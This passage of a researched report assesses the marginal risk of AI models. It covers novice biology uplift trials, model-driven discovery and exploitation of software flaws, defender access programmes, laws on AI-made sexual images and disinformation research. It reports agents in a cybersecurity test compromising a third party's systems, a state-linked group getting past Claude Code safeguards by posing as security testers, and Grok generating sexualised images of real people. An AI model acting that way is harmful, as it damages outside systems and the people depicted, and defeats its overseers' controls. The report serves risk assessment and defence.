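While the companies were making these decisions, Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial so far of novices doing laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model.

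The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

Unlike the main result, the secondary results suggest that the model helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The model users also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But this result deserves less weight than the main one, because the researchers ran several such comparisons and access to the model can itself affect attendance.

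Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher among model users. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped many more of them finish. This could happen if an obstacle remains late in the work, but also if the models helped a little throughout.

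Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues used similar models in the other major trial that month and got a very different result. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets had a comparison group of experts, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

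The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A person can do well on such a test by copying the model's answer, so a large uplift partly reflects the model's own ability and may not mean that the person can do anything new. The samples were also small, with 10 people doing most of the written problems and 47 doing the programming tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, compares the two trials and infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

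### Newer trials and judgements

Since then, developers have mostly gone back to testing written plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, recruited people with some scientific education but no degree in the relevant field. One group planned an attack with only public tools, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it the next day. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

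The developer Reflection used a different comparison in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data included a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but this does not follow from a comparison with a rolling baseline, since both models might help a great deal.

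Anthropic has become more definite about its own models. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model still fell short of the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. About 16 months earlier, Anthropic had said that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. Its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 has crossed that threshold does not show that Opus 4 had done so.

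| Study | Models tested | Published | Compared with | Uplift in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | January 2024 | Internet | None detected in plans |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | January 2024 | Internet | Mild and inconclusive in written answers |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | Internet | None detected in completing laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | February 2026 | Internet | 4.16-fold on computer-based problems |
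| Gupta and colleagues | A model before release | July 2026 | Public tools | Not confirmed in plans |
| Reflection | Beam, before release | November 2026 | Kimi K3 | No significant difference in plans |

### What a null result can show

A null result, in which researchers detect no difference, is more reassuring if the study could have detected a small one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the central tasks. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few participants succeeded that, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

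Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The study therefore had about a two-in-three chance of missing a model that nearly doubled the number of successful novices. The plausible range for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The absolute figure is more informative. Whatever the true ratio, 73 of the 77 people with unfiltered access to the best models of the day did not finish in eight weeks. That is fairly strong evidence that those models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who might have more time or a skilled partner, but who would also have to obtain the fully equipped laboratory and materials that the trial supplied.

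The assessment also depends on what the participants had to do. A good written plan may fail in the laboratory, so uplift in planning can overstate the danger. But poor laboratory results may also come from bad plans. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), from a project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examines chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA-assembly task in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants in this task had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand.

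The original analysis counted 56 of the model users as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the handwork look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the handwork could be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

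If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, with better advice but no improvement in manual skill. The estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a failure to make workable choices, a problem that a model could solve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made.

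The trial's age is a serious limitation. It was published nearly eight months after it began, and two new models came out before the participants had finished. Developers can avoid this delay by testing a model before release, but they then tend to rely on small trials of written plans, which give weaker evidence than a long laboratory trial.

A null result goes out of date sooner than a positive one, because a better model might help novices who gained nothing from a 2025 model. If novices gained a lot in 2025, they will probably gain at least as much from a better model, unless safeguards prevent it. The internet group's results stay useful longer than either, because they measure what novices can do without AI, and later researchers can use them to check a fixed baseline.

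### Reassurance or warning

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the laboratory trial. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some see it as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice, while others think the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The second group can point to test scores that have kept rising. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded questions that the model refused, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

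Those who find the null results reassuring have good reasons to distrust such scores. Models already outscored most expert virologists on this test in 2025, yet the novices with access to them still mostly failed in the laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas a beginner may not know which details to mention or may miss a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. OpenAI acknowledges in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that tests built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory evidence. The low scores Reilly and colleagues found for choosing the next experiment are another reason for distrust.

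The claim that tacit knowledge protects us has also lost some support. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. The transcripts show that bad advice was another obstacle, and robots may take over some of the handwork. Anyone who argues that manual skills are a barrier has to identify which skills are still difficult and how many people fail because of them.

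On the present evidence, the null result supports only the conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large advantage in the laboratory. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test scores are more current, but nobody can reliably convert them into a chance of success in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with today's models would help settle the dispute, because the two explanations predict different results. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, novices with better models should again do about as well as those without. If the main obstacle was bad advice, many more of them should now assemble the DNA correctly, and some should complete the steps that follow. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

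## How defences and law change the assessment

Repeating the laboratory trial with today's models would show how much the models have improved, but not how well the rest of the world could cope with the improvement. Marginal risk also depends on software updates, police, courts and online platforms, which can change even when the model doesn't. The same model can be more dangerous in its first month than in its twelfth, and become dangerous again if someone stops paying for the defences.

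In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues made two trial assessments of open-weight models. They found low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images. Anyone can check the assumptions behind these assessments against the events of 2026 to see how defences and law change the assessment.

### Why the danger depends on the date

Software is a convenient example because its delays are measurable. When a company learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, publishes it and waits for users to install it. An attacker can work out the flaw from the patch and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anyone who installs the patch before the exploit is ready is safe from it.

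In an invented example, an attacker needs 30 days to write the exploit without a model and one day with it. The table shows how long a user remains vulnerable, depending on how quickly they install the patch.

| Situation | Patch installed after | Vulnerable days without the model | Vulnerable days with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11 days | 0 | 10 | 10 |
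| Users speed up their updates | 3 days | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| An employer cuts its IT staff | 40 days | 10 | 39 | 29 |

Faster updates remove most of the model's marginal risk, while the staff cuts nearly triple it. The staff cuts also leave users vulnerable to attackers who have no model, much as platforms that reduce moderation let in more propaganda of every kind.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, though often only after a delay. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* how it tried to check its code with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The experiments showed some promise, but false alarms made the method impractical until newer models became available.

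An assessor who tests a model on the day of its release does so when defenders are least prepared, and may overestimate the lasting risk. Assuming that defenders will catch up can lead an assessor to underestimate it, because some never do.

### What the low verdict assumed

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that attackers start with an advantage, because a defender has to worry about every flaw and an attacker needs only one that is usable. But people had used automated tools to find flaws for many years, and those tools had helped defenders too. In early 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open-weight models.

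They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and expected defenders to invest in using them. They also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

### Who gets the best models first

In 2026, developers chose to give defenders the strongest models first. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had previously done this with a new model. SecurityWeek lists Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the members of Anthropic's programme, called Project Glasswing.

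OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, a model with this rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It then planned to open the most advanced security features to a small group of testers before extending them to other approved defenders.

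The assumption about access still holds, but for a different reason. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit from better access to their own systems, which lets them spot signs of an attack at machine speed. That advantage is fairly durable, but the lead in 2026 depends on a few companies continuing to restrict their best models and on no one else releasing anything as good. OpenAI writes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare".

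Some defenders also have less of a lead than others. A large bank in Project Glasswing has had Mythos Preview since the spring, but a small hospital depends on its suppliers to find and fix flaws. Safeguards also hinder defenders, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

Restricting customer access does not control what a model does inside the company. OpenAI reports that agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests compromised a third party's systems, which it calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, although Astra was not involved. The harm did not require a malicious user, so an assessment that covers only misuse would have missed it.

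### Finding flaws and fixing them

Models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports on a security-tuned version of Astra that OpenAI released to selected customers in November. The model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and Mozilla soon began issuing fixes. This is close to what the optimists of 2024 imagined. The defender got the model's findings first, had the staff to deal with them, and could send repairs to users automatically.

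Few software projects are as well equipped as Firefox. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduces a scheme to help the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom face a growing number of reports with no extra time to sort through them. The announcement concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users". OpenAI has since published figures for its open-source work:

| Stage | Number |
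|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 |
| Findings | 858 |
| Patches produced | 263 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 |

About one finding in six had led to an accepted patch. The true repair rate is probably higher, since some findings will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates and other patches were presumably on the way. But users still have to install a patch after the maintainers accept it.

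OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to this work, which is some evidence for the assumption that defenders would invest. But most of the figures suggest a shortage of people who can review repairs, and credits for using a model don't directly add reviewers.

OpenAI's largest project concerned the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. The company's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that confirmed 948 flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it.

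Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. For those flaws, the model's discovery gave attackers less new information, so its marginal risk is smaller. The earlier discussion also suggests that, for many flaws, getting someone to repair them was harder than finding them.

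### From finding flaws to exploiting them

For a while, models were much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. This gap favours defenders, because they can repair a flaw without exploiting it. Anthropic found a large gap when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, where finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. The few exploits the model wrote worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections. OpenAI similarly judged GPT-5.6 Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

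The gap has since narrowed. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models recent security patches and asked them to write working exploits for the flaws the patches fixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is by Irregular, an outside tester that sets models security challenges on real software and hardware.

| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
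|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits, from 18 patches | Claude Opus 4.8: 2 | Claude Mythos Preview: 8 |
| Full Windows exploits, from 21 patches | Claude Opus 4.8: 0 | Claude Mythos Preview: 8 |
| Linux exploits, from 1,724 flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 |
| Irregular's hard challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| Irregular's elite challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0 | GPT-6 Astra: 0 |

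Bot Mutiny attributes the 948 exploits in the Linux row to GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian report on the same project, attributes the work and its cost to the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both accounts give the same number of exploits, but it is less clear how much of the rise from 166 to 948 came from the newest model.

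OpenNET also reports that OpenAI tried the exploits against a more heavily protected version of Linux, which Google uses for a hacking competition. Only 21 of the 948 gave full control, so the defences stopped about 98% of them without anyone having to repair the individual flaws. But the project nearly matched human competitors, who had demonstrated only 26 such exploits in that competition in all of 2026.

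Mozilla had already redesigned part of Firefox to rule out a whole type of attack, and its logs showed Mythos Preview repeatedly trying that type of attack and failing. Defences of this kind remain useful as models improve, at least until a model finds a way around the design.

Still, the balance seems to have changed dramatically. The exploits cost about $1,279 each, by OpenNET's figures, while hacking competitions pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable one. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because a prize has to cover a researcher's time and failed attempts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Astra also built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do under OpenAI's test conditions.

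### How much time is left to install a patch

Criminals do much of their damage by exploiting flaws that companies have already patched, because some users have not yet installed the patch. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take specialists weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

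Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. For the 18 patches in the test, a median of 19 days passed between the patch appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release to users. Someone watching the code could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before most users could install the patch. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. With Microsoft's automatic update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices, and a forced restart comes only on day 11.

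These tests leave out some of an attacker's work, such as choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, and the Firefox exploits ran against one component of the browser. Xiao and colleagues argue that writing the exploit has historically depended on scarce expertise more than any other step. If so, the arithmetic of the three-step project in the previous section applies, and a model that removes this obstacle could add far more risk than earlier models did.

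The added risk falls mainly on organisations that used to be safe. WannaCry infected many computers that were still unpatched 59 days after the fix was released, so organisations that take months to update were already vulnerable to human attackers. Updating within two weeks was usually fast enough to stay ahead of those attackers, but it may not be fast enough now.

Repairs can temporarily increase risk, because attackers can learn from each published patch where a flaw was. A project that repairs hundreds of Linux flaws at once protects systems that are updated, but it also makes the remaining systems easier to attack. Medical devices and industrial equipment are especially exposed, since their owners often can't update them quickly or at all.

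This limits what early access can achieve. A defender with a better model can find old flaws before attackers do, but once a patch is public, an attacker needs only a model good enough to exploit that one flaw. The defender's better model doesn't protect users who haven't installed the patch. Mozilla has responded by releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, but the delay is still much longer than the 12 hours Mythos Preview needed.

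Microsoft's ratings may also need to change. The company had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, though it developed a full exploit for only one of the flaws rated unlikely. Organisations that use such ratings to decide what to patch first rely on a judgement about human attackers.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

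Tests like these measure the chance of success but provide little information about how many people are trying. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The group got past the safeguards partly by posing as security testers. Anthropic then found and banned the accounts.

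One campaign cannot show how much harm models have added, because a state-backed group could have attacked the same organisations without a model. Better evidence would be a continuing record of how soon after each patch attackers first use the flaw, and how many victims they reach. If attackers began using flaws much sooner, that would suggest that the laboratory results also apply to real attacks, but investigators would still need to recover the attackers' tools or their conversations with a model to show that models were the cause.

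### What this means for open-weight models

Almost all of this evidence concerns closed models, most of them restricted, while the 2024 verdict was about open-weight ones. Xiao and colleagues provide the nearest substitute for a direct test. They tested Anthropic's publicly available models with the safeguards switched off, roughly as an attacker could run an open-weight model. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two Firefox exploits and came close to completing a Windows one. An open-weight model of the same ability would presumably do about as well. In mid-2026, then, a model somewhat below the best could exploit a few newly patched flaws, but it could not do what Mythos Preview did.

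If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by a year or less, models as capable as Mythos Preview will be downloadable during 2027. Defenders have until then to find and fix existing flaws. A year is long enough to do this for Firefox and probably for most of Linux, but not for equipment that its owners replace every 15 years. The head start also won't help with flaws in code that programmers haven't written yet.

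An open-weight model also lacks the safeguards that a developer can use to obstruct attackers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably doubted such safeguards because defenders also routinely look for flaws, and a company can't easily tell who is asking. OpenAI has responded by approving users in advance, which avoids part of that problem but is impossible for a model that anyone can download.

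Kapoor and colleagues' verdict of low marginal risk was reasonable when models could not do much with the flaws they found, but it should not be applied to models that can. The added risk from the open-weight models of late 2026 is probably still well below what the headline figures for closed models suggest, but that is an inference from substitutes. Running the same patch test on the best open-weight models would be cheap and would replace the inference with a measurement.

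### Fake sexual images

The second assessment was pessimistic from the start. People had been making fake sexual images with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk, because users could adapt open-weight models to produce images of a specific person, and others could then use the adapted models without any editing skill. Their paper cited several real incidents with identifiable victims.

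Defence looked hard because many of these models run on a laptop or a phone. Kapoor and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop the models from spreading, but they thought platforms and governments could act against models adapted for this purpose and against the distribution of the images. They were unsure how well laws would work where people share images anonymously or over encrypted channels.

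Legislators have since concentrated on distribution. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Britain had already banned sharing them, and in February 2026 its law against creating them took effect, which applies even if the creator never shows them to anyone.

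Authorities and companies have also taken legal action against "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. Several of the sites later went offline or blocked visitors from California. In 2025, Meta sued a company that had advertised a nudify app on its platforms.

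A website is an easier target for enforcement than a model file because it needs advertising, a payment service and hosting. If a site closes, someone with a suitable computer can still run an open-weight model at home, but many customers of these sites may lack the patience or skill to do so. Closing a site can therefore reduce the number of attempts.

### The Grok episode

In the last days of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group did not examine the users' requests, so its figure does not show how many images depicted real people without their consent.

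X first limited image generation to paying users, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

Grok is a closed model, so its owner could change its behaviour within weeks, which no developer can do for copies of an open-weight model. During those weeks, though, Grok gave the public much of what had made open-weight image models unusually dangerous in 2024, and users had a built-in audience and no software to install. An assessor who included Grok in the baseline would have found that an open-weight image model added less risk than before, even though total harm had risen. When X restricted Grok, the open-weight model's marginal risk rose again without any change to the model.

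### Less risk or less tolerance

A new criminal offence shows that a society will tolerate less of a harm, but it may not reduce the amount of harm. The formula for risk helps to separate changes in tolerance from changes in harm. Fear of prosecution could reduce the number of attempts, closing a nudify service could make attempts less likely to succeed, and quick removal could reduce the harm that each image does. Quick removal is the most likely of these effects, since platforms face penalties for ignoring requests. However, the victim must first learn that the image exists, and removal does not reach copies in private chats.

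The Grok episode gives reason to doubt that the law deters people from publishing fake intimate images, since doing so had been a federal crime in the United States for more than seven months when the episode began. It is an imperfect test, however, because many of the images showed people in underwear or swimwear, which the Act's definition of an intimate image probably doesn't cover, and the duty to remove images within 48 hours had not yet taken effect.

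A count of removed images would also be inconclusive, because it could rise if people made more of them, if more victims reported them, or if platforms got better at responding. Surveys of potential victims avoid most of this problem. In late 2024, before the Act, the child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said someone had made a fake nude of them.

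A clear fall from 6% in a comparable survey would be good evidence that this abuse has become less common, though not that the Act was the reason. An unchanged figure would be harder to interpret, because the tools have become easier to use since 2024 and the law might have prevented a rise. The verdict of considerable marginal risk still seems right for the open-weight models themselves, because these laws do not remove models from the computers of people who already have them.

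## Disinformation from 2019 to 2024: why fears were revised downward

Disinformation is harder to trace than fake sexual images, which people can report when they find themselves depicted, and which researchers can study by surveying potential victims. People who believe a false story don't know it has misled them, and voters who change their minds can rarely say which of many influences was responsible. Assessors have therefore had to rely on forecasts, survey experiments and counts of known cases. Most forecasts from 2019 to early 2023 were worrying. By the end of 2024, after a year of elections around the world, several prominent researchers thought the fears were overblown.

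### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, phishing, and abusive or faked social media posts. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

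The full model was weak by later standards. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build an equivalent. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

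Over the next nine months, OpenAI published larger versions in stages while outside partners studied the unreleased ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | no score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
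| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Each GPT-2 release involved an informal marginal risk assessment. In May, OpenAI argued that many others could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to publish. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. In November, *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave as a reason for publishing the full model that its output was only slightly more credible than the previous version's.

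That last comparison uses a rolling baseline, and such baselines can understate cumulative change. The final step added only 0.19 points, but the last two together added 0.84. A comparison with human writing is more informative. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

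OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but most of a detector's alarms can be false even at that rate if few posts are machine-written. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and a detector were right about 95% of posts of either kind, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts by people, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Because detectors did not reach that level, nobody could reliably count how much propaganda was machine-written.

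By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but had not found extremists doing so. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

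Some observers thought OpenAI had overdone it. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released a similar model in stages. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice. Researchers might one day have to handle far more powerful systems, he argued, and somebody had to create the examples they would learn from.

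### What researchers expected next

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and wrote much better. OpenAI gave early access to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reports that GPT-3 excelled at producing many short messages on a single theme, such as climate change denial, and did reasonably well at rewriting news stories with a slant. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that the researchers had chosen from GPT-3's best work.

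CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help propagandists write far more. But it judged that "no currently existing autonomous system" could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 American election (quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, 2021). CSET called a flood of automated propaganda plausible but not inevitable. It advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread messages instead of trying to work out who or what had written them.

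Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a collaboration between CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory that drew on a workshop with 30 experts. They expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists, including firms that run campaigns for hire. They also expected new tactics, such as chatbots that talk to targets one at a time, and thought campaigns would become harder to discover, because investigators often catch them by spotting the same wording on many accounts, and a model can word every post differently.

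There were already signs that one person could do a lot with a language model. A researcher had retrained a public model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. In October 2019, when Idaho asked for public comments on a change to its Medicaid programme, a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

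The forecast stated with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but it was much less certain how they would be useful, or how much. That depended on several unknowns, including whether propagandists would invest in the technology and when easy-to-use tools would reach the public. ChatGPT, released two months before the forecast, largely settled when such tools would arrive.

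### How much a propagandist saves

Forecasts like these assumed that models would make propaganda cheaper, and Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out by how much. He compared people who write posts themselves with people who review a model's drafts and discard the bad ones:

*cost per usable post = (cost of reviewing a draft + cost of generating it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable*

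From press reports on the wages and quotas of Russian propagandists, he estimated that a post written by a person costs about 44 cents on average. Generating a draft with a model costs about 1 cent. He assumed that a person can review a draft between 2 and 10 times as fast as they can write a post. At five times as fast, reviewing a draft costs 8.8 cents. The cost of a usable post then depends on how many of the model's drafts are good enough to use.

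| Share of drafts usable | Cost per usable post | Saving compared with 44 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 cents | none |
| 25% | 39 cents | 11% |
| 50% | 20 cents | 55% |
| 75% | 13 cents | 70% |

Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 combinations of assumptions. On average, a model started to pay for itself when about 25% of its drafts were usable, so even a fairly unreliable model is worth using. A model with at least 75% usable drafts could save more than $3 million over a campaign of 10 million tweets. The reviewer's time is the most important cost, ahead of computing.

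These savings apply to writing but not to distribution. If writing is a fifth of a campaign's budget, a 70% saving on it cuts the total by 14%. Governments had also run large campaigns without language models. Operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets before December 2021, by Musser's rough count from data that Twitter released.

### Whether GPT-3's propaganda persuaded people

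Cheap propaganda is useful only if it persuades people. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, using six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two from the original and some unrelated propaganda as a guide to style. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two topics and stated whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. For comparison, they also stated whether they agreed with the claims on the other four topics, which they had not read about.

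| What people had read on the topic | Share agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article per topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7% |

How to interpret this experiment depends on the baseline. A GPT-3 article raised agreement by 19 points compared with reading nothing, but by about 4 points less than existing propaganda did. GPT-3 was therefore highly persuasive, but on its own it did not make propaganda more persuasive. It achieved nearly the same effect with much less work.

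Only the score in the last row is higher than the original propaganda's, and it probably overstates GPT-3's performance. The best articles were those that scored highest in this same survey, so some may have done so by chance. Propagandists would have to run a separate test to find out which articles worked, although many already test messages on one platform before using them on others.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a similar result for short messages. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets. Participants recognised the false ones slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89) than when people had (0.92).

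In both experiments, the researchers showed people text that most would never have come across, or would have scrolled past, outside a survey. The experiments therefore measured how well the text persuaded people who were shown it, but not whether it would reach them and hold their attention, which is probably where most propaganda fails. Goldstein told Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, that using AI in a campaign does not make the campaign effective. However, GPT-3 was well behind the best models by the time the results came out in 2024, and the team expected newer models to be at least as persuasive.

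### What happened in the 2024 elections

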